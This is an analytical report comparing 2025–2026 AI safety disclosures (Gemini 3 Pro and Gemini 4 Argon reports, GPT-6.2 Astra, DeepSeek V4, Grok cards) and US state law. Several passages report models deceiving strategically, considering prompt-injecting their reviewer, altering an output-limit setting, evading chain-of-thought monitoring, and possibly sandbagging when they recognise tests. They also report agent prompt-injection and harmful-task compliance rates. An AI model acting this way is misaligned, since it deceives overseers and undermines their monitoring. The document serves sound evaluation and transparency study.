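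Test awareness may also have distorted the biology results. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, and some scores fell slightly. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two leading experts thought the model weak at inventing threats. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them, intentionally or not. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, and ordinary variation between them could produce a similar disagreement. OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model at the Critical level in biology by working out four scenarios in detail.

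Outside evidence on hacking was clearer. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, but more slowly and at greater cost, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI stressed that its results were a lower bound on the models' abilities. In its own tests, the security company Irregular found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

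AISI tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Two weeks before GPT-6.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model at the Critical level, only to selected security teams. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. In the honeypot test, it stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, with about seven violations per 10,000 runs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* then argued that OpenAI had put comparable capabilities on open sale with GPT-6.2, and that banks must therefore assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

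This overstates what a new customer can do. OpenAI planned to give the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests only to the smaller group it had separately approved for Daybreak Red. But as with Anthropic's Fable 5, only the safeguards keep an ordinary customer from using the underlying capability. Readers of the card therefore need to know how often determined attackers got past the safeguards at least as much as how well the model hacks without them.

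The following week OpenAI introduced another version for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, called simply GPT-6.2. According to Geekweek's Polish report on the release, *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, OpenAI specified that its ratings applied to the version of 23 November. Unlike GPT-6.2 Sol, that version also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for self-improvement. Someone who relied on the name alone could easily apply the wrong rating.

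## Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon: safety reports for Google's later previews

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in 2025 and published its model card three weeks later. For its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks in November 2025, the month of release. The severe-risk report for Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, was longer, at 217 pages. But Google did not write such a report for every model in between, and the model card for Argon is dated 13 days after the first outside users got the model.

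### A card and a report in the same month

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives November 2025 as the date of both the card and the model's release. In its index, Google DeepMind dates the latest version of the card to 18 November. That version links to the 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so users could probably read both documents at release or soon after.

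Google did not call Gemini 3 Pro a preview in its model card or give any other release stage. It listed six places where people could use the model, including the Gemini app and Google Cloud. Customers had to look elsewhere to find out whether preview terms applied, such as two weeks' notice before withdrawal. For safety documents, at least, the release label mattered less than in March 2025, when Google cited the "experimental" release as its reason for having no card.

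The card's everyday safety scores were still hard to use because Google DeepMind again published only changes from the previous model. Policy violations in answers to text fell by 10.4 percentage points compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while those in answers about images rose by 3.1 points.

### Five kinds of danger

For its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google applied version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, issued in September 2025. As before, it compared the model with critical capability levels and the lower alert thresholds that warn of them. But it now tried to estimate how much extra harm a model would cause in the real world, whereas it had previously looked mainly at what a model could do. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical capability level.

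| Danger | Main tests | Result | Google's conclusion | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons information | Experts seek help with each stage of an attack | Mostly saved time; too little detail or novelty | Below the alert threshold | Full tests on an earlier version, a few on the final one |
| Cyberattacks | 12 hard challenges; 13 simulated complete attacks | 11 of 12; 0 of 13 | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level | Final, for the 12 hard challenges |
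| Manipulation | 610 people talk to a chatbot or read flashcards | More effective than flashcards, similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Several, including the final one |
| Automated AI research | Five RE-Bench tasks | Average of 1.04, where 1 is a good human solution | Substantially below the alert threshold | Several, including the final one |
| Misalignment | 11 challenges in situational awareness, four in stealth | 3 of 11; 1 of 4 | Below the critical level | Earlier |

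In the weapons tests, experts compared the model's answers with what they could find online. Its answers on nuclear weapons were accurate and usable but contained little new information. Its answers on other weapons lacked detail and correct sequences of steps. Outside testers found that the model saved trained people time but was of little use to less trained people and sometimes hindered them.

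Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work using either AI models or the internet alone. OpenAI had no such evidence when it released o1-preview. But the trial tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, not its successor, and Google gave no figures from the trial.

The new framework made the most difference to the weapons assessment. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the old alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on questions about copying and combining DNA, and about as well on virology, but stayed below the new alert threshold. Google said the new threshold better matched real harm, which may be true, since a model can answer exam questions well without helping anyone build a weapon. But Google published neither threshold,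 so readers can't tell how much of the change came from better measurement and how much from a higher threshold. Google still kept its safeguards against weapons requests.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Google DeepMind gave the new model 75 attempts at each challenge and the old one 100. Better software around the model may explain part of the gain, since Google added a web search tool and let the model take more steps. The model solved two of the 11 challenges through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

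With that set nearly exhausted, Google turned to 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, in which the agent has to find a weakness, break in, explore the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google relied heavily on this result, which it called preliminary, to conclude that the model was below the critical level. All-or-nothing scoring gives little warning of progress, because a model scores zero whether it fails at the first step or the last. AISI avoids this problem by also counting the steps a model completes.

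For the manipulation test, Google recruited people in the UK through an online platform. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative methods it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured whether participants had changed their opinion and whether they would donate money or sign a petition. The odds of a change in belief were up to 3.6 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. If 20% of the flashcard readers had changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of the chatbot's users had changed theirs.

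Google found no significant difference in effect between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a study of this size could miss a modest difference. However, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision.

The critical levels for AI research are far above anything RE-Bench measures. A model reaches one if it can fully replace any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at about the same cost, and the other if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster. Google argues that a model with a low RE-Bench score is unlikely to speed up the whole field, but a high score would not show that a model could replace a research team.

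Google considers its misalignment tests exploratory. The most worrying result came from outside testers, who found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists accepted that this could affect people using real agents in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. That argument is reasonable for severe harm, but a customer about to give the model access to an inbox would also want to know which circumstances the testers meant.

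### Earlier versions and unnamed testers

Google DeepMind gave outside testers a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and used such a version for most of its weapons tests and all of its misalignment tests. It compared the earlier and final versions on general benchmarks, found no material change in capability, and repeated a few weapons tests on the final version as a precaution. It did not publish the two versions' scores side by side, unlike OpenAI, which had done so for some tests of o1-preview.

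Google's argument also covers only capability, so the outside finding about deception may not describe the model that people used.

As in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google did not name the outside testers or say how many there were, calling them "third party evaluator(s)" throughout. Without names, readers can't judge how independent the testers were or look for their own accounts. Google wrote that the testers' findings informed its conclusions about critical levels, but did not say who in the company approved the release.

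### One report for a whole family

Google DeepMind's nine-page *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) has a table of results for the same five dangers and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. Google ran most of these tests in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer, and again concluded that the model had reached no critical level.

Google should have reported some of the results in more detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on RE-Bench rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task it cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. According to Google DeepMind's earlier report, one of these requires an agent to notice that a setting limits the length of its answers and to change that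 setting. Google judged that the model was still below the alert threshold because its results on other challenges were inconsistent.

On hacking, Deep Think mode, which reasons for longer, did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its higher running costs. A developer therefore can't assume that its most expensive setting is the most dangerous one.

In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only one safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro. By then Google had also published model cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Its model card index has no entry for a Gemini 3.5 Pro.

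This fits Google's policy of one full report per model family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, describes even that model as part of the Gemini 3 family. But the family was nine months old by then, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains support Kevin Bankston's objection to the policy.

### A lower tier of thresholds

Google revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) before it released Argon. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, added "tracked capability levels" for dangers that could cause significant but not severe harm, with one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness.

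The second is a tracked level that used to be a critical level. In November 2025, a model would have reached the critical level if its stealth and situational awareness meant that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Version 3.1 defines the tracked level in almost the same words. Google only has to assess the remaining risk for a tracked level, whereas for a critical level it has to write a safety case, which explains why the risk is acceptable in a form that outsiders or colleagues can assess.

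The change also added requirements. Under version 3.0, Google treated misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Version 3.1 requires periodic assessments, which also cover risky uses of the model inside Google. Still, it is hard to see why a model that might significantly undermine human control belongs in the tier for less than severe harm.

Google normally assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company gets access. A footnote lets it skip that assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible body within Google finds the remaining risk acceptable. This exception makes sense for a model that writes marketing copy, but less so for one that can break into networks, whose release to a small group is low-risk only if the vetting works and no one else gains access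 to a tester's account.

Google may also consider other companies' models. If a similarly capable model with weak safeguards is already available, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each can cite the others to justify its own releases, and the standard falls for all of them.

In the framework, Google does not promise to publish a report for users. If a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. The long public report on Argon therefore went beyond what the framework required.

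### Argon's first two weeks

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google planned to give these defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, and to release Gemini 4 Argon next to paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers. Google said it had to release such capabilities in phases to do so safely, and that it was still adjusting the safeguards using early testers' feedback.

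Google's launch claims were mainly about what Argon could do. It scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, which Google called the best result yet. On CWE-bench, which tests the repair of security flaws, it scored 68% and tied for first place. Google also said Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by other leading models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. Help Net Security pointed out that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Outsiders therefore could not check the claim.

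Google said that internal and external teams had tested the safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse. Help Net Security's account of the launch includes no results from those tests. Google DeepMind's index dates the Argon card to 13 October, the day of the general release. Google published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the same day. The long report is dated only October. The public therefore seems to have had no detailed safety document for Argon during the restricted release. However, the index gives the date of a card's latest version, so an earlier one may have existed.

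Anthropic and OpenAI had both published system cards on the first day of comparable restricted releases earlier in the year. Google had a better case for waiting than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Fairwind members were specialists it had chosen and could brief privately. But the members were getting a more dangerous version than the public would, and the owners of the systems they examined had an interest in knowing how often the model went beyond its instructions.

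On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers would have access to the model. Willison (2026) noted on release day that people could use it through the API or a $100-a-month subscription. The safety report appeared in time for these users, but it applies only partly to the version Fairwind members had. Google assessed dangerous capabilities on a model without safeguards, which is close to the Fairwind version. Its tests of the cyber safeguards are relevant only to customers whose version has them.

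### Early access for the US government

During the restricted Fairwind phase, Google was also taking part in a voluntary US process in which developers give the government access to a model before general release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* quotes Google as saying it was "actively engaged" in the process "while we gradually expand access".

The statement that The Indian Express quotes does not name an agency, describe any tests or say whether officials could ask for a delay. The public learned that Google had taken part and little else. When AISI tests a model, by contrast, it often publishes its own results, which readers can compare with the developer's. (European Union law imposes separate reporting duties.)

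OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had gone through a US government access process in June and also moved from restricted to general release in 13 days, though the matching interval may be a coincidence. It is also unclear how free a company is to refuse such a process. Anthropic had suspended two models in June after the government issued an export-control directive, and Google had good reason to avoid a similar dispute.

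If officials' tests of Argon led Google to strengthen a safeguard, the tests were useful even though nobody published them. But customers can't treat participation as a sign of safety, because a company can take part whatever the officials find.

### What Google reported about Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than eight times as long as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Its main conclusion, quoted in Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the critical level for cyberattacks, the critical level for weapons as it applies to biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google said it had added safeguards in response.

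The word "approaching" makes this conclusion hard to interpret, because a model can approach a critical level and still be some way below it. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind had used a firmer category for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at" a critical level, and said it would add safeguards accordingly. The difference matters because Google has to make a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level. Mowshowitz also found the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing.

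Google added three new broad assessments, covering how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind, the danger of losing control of its models, and the models' tendency to misbehave. It said it did so because capabilities were advancing quickly and it owed the public more transparency. Mowshowitz thinks such overall judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. He found Google's practical decisions reasonable so far, but noted that none of the leading developers would commit to anything.

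Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that coding takes up a quarter of a research project, and the rest goes on choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project still takes 80% as long as before, which makes it only 1.25 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.33 times as fast.

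Google has partly automated some of its engineering work. Help Net Security reports that Argon agents rewrote more than 800,000 lines of code for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system in a safer programming language. The new code was still going through audits, tests and review before Google would use it. If people have to check all the output, the time they have for review limits how much the agents can speed up the work.

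The framework allows Google to use evidence from its own laboratory in this assessment. Google DeepMind reasons that an outsider might put more effort into misusing a model than Google puts into testing it, but is unlikely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research. This argument is persuasive, and such evidence is probably better than another benchmark. But outsiders cannot check the evidence, and the finding describes only Google's progress so far. It could become outdated if staff learned to use Argon better, even if the model stayed the same.

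### Safeguards and outside tests

The Gemini 4 Argon report has about eight pages on safeguards against misuse, while the Gemini 3 Pro report had only a few paragraphs on testing them. Google DeepMind divided the tests into two groups. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards respond to the kinds of request they should. Robustness tests measure how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, taking into account how serious each jailbreak is. A safeguard needs both, because a classifier that resists attackers can still miss a danger it was not built to recognise. Google also reported independent outside tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

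Surprisingly, Google devoted about 15 pages of the report to manipulation and only about seven to its main assessment of hacking, the danger most closely connected with the restricted release. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview had a similarly short section on hacking.

For everyday use, Google reported that Argon invented facts less than a third as often as before and was less likely to continue with tasks it could not complete. It also resisted prompt injection better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on every test, and Mowshowitz considered its resistance world class. In its summary, though, Google wrote only that the model withstood these attacks "in most test scenarios", without giving the success rates that someone connecting Argon to an inbox needs.

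Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating because he often could not tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of choosing its comparisons selectively. It sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case, he wrote, was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google could have avoided this criticism by giving both older models' scores on every test.

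### When the model recognises a test

Google DeepMind had checked whether Gemini 3 Pro could detect that it was being tested, and found that it clearly recognised an artificial environment in a number of transcripts. During one stealth challenge, it considered whether the "reviewer" watching it was another AI model that it could manipulate with a prompt injection. Google looked for cases in which the model had deliberately done badly and found none.

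Google also measured whether people could follow Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought. It rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's answer. These figures suggest that the transcripts are legible, but they don't measure whether the transcripts leave out parts of the model's reasoning.

Mowshowitz says Argon recognises tests much more often, and saw evidence both for and against this having distorted the results. Argon's chain of thought is normally readable. The model can often evade monitoring of that text when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

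Test awareness weakens some of Google's conclusions more than others. If Argon did worse in tests because it recognised them, any finding that it is below a threshold becomes less reliable. Google's statement that it could not rule out dangerous hacking and biology skills would remain valid. The finding on AI research is also fairly reliable, to the extent that it depends on the actual pace of work at Google.

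Good behaviour in alignment tests is the hardest result to trust. Mowshowitz quotes a transcript in which Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. Argon decided not to, reasoning that otherwise "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason would not apply if the model thought nobody was studying it.

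## DeepSeek, xAI and surveys of model cards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published long safety documents for their strongest models of 2026, including some previews that few people could use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview that anyone could download, with an eight-page model card that contained no safety test results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published safety results for its Grok models, but two of the results for agents were much worse in one card than in the card before it.

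### DeepSeek V4: from preview to official release

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that a preview of its V4 models was "live & open-sourced". It published a technical report and the weights of a large model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash, and made both models available through its API the same day. It also redirected two older model names to V4-Flash until it retired them in July, so customers whose software still used the old names were using a preview, whether or not they had chosen to.

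DeepSeek (2026) covered V4's capabilities thoroughly in its technical report. At its highest reasoning setting, V4-Pro solved 80.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. V4-Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 7.7% with reasoning switched off to 37.7% at the highest setting. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models at reasoning. It also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main programming model, and 52% said yes.

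The report gives safety no such attention. Its table of contents lists no section on the subject, and its chapters on training and evaluation include no tests of refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection or help with weapons. DeepSeek could have used records it already keeps to measure at least some misbehaviour by agents, such as how often they went beyond their tasks. Its system runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated environments for training and testing agents) at once and records every command and its result. DeepSeek uses these records to resume interrupted training, trace changes and replay sessions.

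DeepSeek (2026) dated its model card 27 April, three days after the release. The card covers V4's architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but has no section on limitations or unsuitable uses and lists no outside testers. DeepSeek described V4 as suitable for "general agent tasks" without explaining what might go wrong in them. The card also omits the word "preview", so someone who read only the card would not have known a finished version was still to come.

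DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro on 13 August, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). On its model page, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, DeepSeek compared the official version's scores with the preview's and wrote that the official version superseded the preview.

| Test | V4-Pro preview | Official V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.7% | 42.7% |
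| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using many different tools) | 55.9% | 74.1% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 12.8% | 62.7% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 52.7% | 83.3% |

The model improved modestly at answering questions and a great deal as an agent. DeepSeek named the agent software it used in programming tests of the official August version but not the software it used for the April preview, so better software may account for part of the gain. Even so, safety tests of the preview would have been a poor guide to the official version. The August page has no safety section and cites the April technical report.

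The most troubling result is the CyberGym score, which matches the 83% Anthropic reported in April for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. Four months later, anyone could download V4-Pro. The two companies ran the test separately, and Mythos Preview stood out more for finding and exploiting new flaws than for its CyberGym score. The matching scores therefore don't show that V4-Pro is equally dangerous, but they are a good reason to test it for those skills.

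### What "preview" means for a downloadable model

A company that hosts a preview on its own computers can change or withdraw it. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, OpenAI improved Operator's attack monitor within a day, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release. DeepSeek cannot do this to copies of V4 on other people's computers. If a researcher found in May that a simple prompt made the preview explain how to produce a nerve agent, DeepSeek could block the prompt in its own API, but everyone who had downloaded the weights in April would still have a model that answered it. The August release replaced the preview only for people who chose to switch.

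Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct how people use them. People can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. DeepSeek has little legal control either. Its API customers must accept its terms of service, but it released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Its licence for some earlier models included a list of forbidden uses.

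The label "preview" on a hosted model means that the model may change or disappear. A downloaded copy stays as it is, so for an open-weight model the label can only mean that a better version may follow. OpenAI's argument for learning about risks from a limited preview doesn't apply to V4, because anyone could download it immediately. Any test for severe misuse of an open-weight model has to come before the preview, because publishing the weights is irreversible.

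V4-Pro's size offers some protection against criminal use. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's example setup for the official version uses a server with four expensive NVIDIA processors. Most criminals don't own such a server, but they can rent access to the model from a hosting company. NVIDIA began offering the official version on 24 August. It told users that it had not developed the model and referred them to DeepSeek's model card.

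Open weights do let outside testers examine the exact version that people use, without asking for access or letting the developer's lawyers review their report, and others can repeat the work years later. A downloadable model would have made it much easier to avoid the confusion over which checkpoint of Mythos Preview each group had tested. But outsiders who depend on the published weights can start only after the release.

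The release of V4 may also affect other developers' decisions. Google's framework allows comparison with other companies' models, and V4 is an obvious candidate because it is downloadable and scores 83% on CyberGym.

### Grok 4 and Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) are each about eight pages long. xAI last updated the first on 20 August 2025, though an earlier version may have existed, and dated the second 7 April 2026. In both, it described the model as already available and gave no release date, so readers can't tell from the cards how long people had been using either model.

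The cards share several tests.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20, single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests in chat | 0% | 0% |
| Went along with malicious agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Fell for prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |
| Lied under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Solved hacking challenges (Cybench) | 43% | 53% |

AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. xAI used no jailbreaks, so the 30% rate applies to a user who simply asks. The same model refused almost every harmful request in chat, so a developer that tested only chat would have missed the problem.

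AgentDojo measures how often prompt injection diverts an agent from a legitimate task, for example by getting it to leak private data. A third of the attacks worked on Grok 4.20.

The comparison may exaggerate how much worse the new model is. For Grok 4, xAI put its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt, and found that these instructions made the agent safer. For Grok 4.20, it relied more on training and did not state whether the agent tests included a similar prompt. xAI could have resolved this uncertainty by rerunning both models under the same conditions.

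xAI left Grok 4 out of the table of agent refusals and prompt injection, although it included the older model in its tables on deception and dangerous capabilities. Readers had to find the 2025 card to notice the decline. The omission may not have been deliberate, because xAI disclosed another decline. In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of scenarios where the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributed this to the new model following system prompts more closely.

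xAI concluded that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. Its own agent results are hard to reconcile with that. It also published no AgentHarm or AgentDojo results for the model's other mode, in which several agents work together.

The assessment of dangerous capabilities is also uneven. On a test about copying and combining pieces of DNA, Grok 4.20 scored 67% and human experts scored 60%, but xAI wrote in the text that the model did worse than people. This was the one laboratory test on which OpenAI's o1-preview had fallen well short of experts in 2024. xAI added filters for requests about restricted biology and chemistry. On hacking, it argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk because its Cybench score was no higher than those of the best existing models. This argument has the same weakness as Google's similar rule.

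xAI reported results for the final version unless it stated otherwise, which is good practice. But it gave outside testers an early version, on which they tested refusals and looked for deception and scheming, and it published neither their names nor their findings.

### Scoring what developers disclose

DeepSeek's card is fairly typical of those on Hugging Face, where technical details are far more common than safety results. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 of these cards and recorded, for each of 11 subjects, whether the card covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered architecture, computing requirements and performance. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. According to a caption, coverage of safety-critical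 subjects is "often" below 50%, but interpretability is the only subject with a figure that low in the text.

The cards were also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section headings, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

In a separate exercise, they scored 50 models on a 100-point scale. A program searched public documents, and three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, mentioned or absent. Safety evaluations and severe risks made up 45 of the points. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Deception was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points, or 74%. The exercise cost less than $3, which makes it easy to repeat, but the paper reports no check of the votes against human judgement.

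xAI's high score shows why such a ranking isn't a ranking of safety. A developer earns the same credit for reporting that 33% of prompt injections succeed as for reporting 2%. The scoring also gives only 3.5 points to a model's version, release date and version history, and none to whether the card came out on time or the tests used the released checkpoint. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost it nothing once the card appeared.

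Like the AI Agent Index, the Atlas depends on what developers publish. If DeepSeek tested V4 for dangerous capabilities privately, it would score no better than a company that had run no tests. A developer can also earn undeserved credit by describing weak tests in detail.

### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, and 75% of the cards contained words related to safety, but only 21% of the models had an acceptable use policy. The number of safety words in a card had almost no relation to the model's popularity. The developer mattered much more, and Meta and Google used more safety words in their cards than Alibaba did in those for its Qwen models.

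Counting words probably makes the cards look better than they are. Chae and colleagues treat any word beginning with "capabilit" as a sign that a card discusses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By that rule, DeepSeek's V4 card would count as discussing these weapons because it mentions the model's "reasoning capabilities".

The proposed safety card would contain more specific information. A developer would disclose which other models had influenced its own, for example by generating training data or judging its answers, because a model can inherit another's biases and refusals that way. The developer would also report how the model responds to harmful requests, including ones disguised as fiction or spread over several messages, and how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards through further training. Each card would apply to only one release and checkpoint, so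 DeepSeek could not have relied on an April card for its August model. Anyone who modified a model would have to update or replace its card.

Chae and colleagues also want developers to write the acceptable use policy into the licence, since a separate policy conflicts with a licence that permits everything. They accept that violations would still be hard to detect. They address the objection that compulsory disclosures are expensive and seldom help the people they are meant for. Their reply is that the readers here are programmers, who can make better use of disclosures than ordinary consumers can. They also acknowledge that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits as a remedy.

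The proposal is useful for tracing where a model came from, but weaker on severe misuse. It makes safety benchmarks optional and has no field for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, so a developer could complete every recommended section for a model like V4 without reporting them. These capabilities matter most in an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals and then use everything it can do.

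## When the law counts a preview as a release

Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model had been out for 22 days, and critics could hold the company only to voluntary promises. California and the European Union (EU) now require safety documents from the developers of the most powerful models, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of the three laws exempts a model because its developer calls it "experimental" or a "preview". Whether a preview counts as a release depends on whom the developer gives the model to and for what purpose.

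### How California defines "deploy"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore cross the threshold during its preview. For example, if a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, opens a preview, and then uses another 0.2 × 10^26 to improve it, only the finished version is a frontier model.

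A developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one. The basic report covers the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It can do this in a model card or system card.

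The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The report would probably not have to include Google's results on prompt injection against its email agent or Operator's misdirected email.

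Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". One outside user is enough, whether or not they pay. But the definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer can therefore send a model to METR or AISI for testing before publishing the report, which must describe the outside evaluators' role.

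Internal use is not deployment either, because no third party receives the model. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The six weeks in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally could easily have fallen between two summaries.

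The act does not specify how much a developer must change a model before it counts as "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides. This matters for previews because developers change them often. A company that updated a preview as often as Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro could set its threshold high enough that none of the updates needed a new report.

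The act also doesn't define a "material modification" to a framework, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. A large developer that makes one must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's 2026 redefinition of its threshold for novel weapons looks material on any ordinary reading. The act allows such changes as long as the developer publishes and justifies them.

### New York's version

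New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now largely copies SB 53. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

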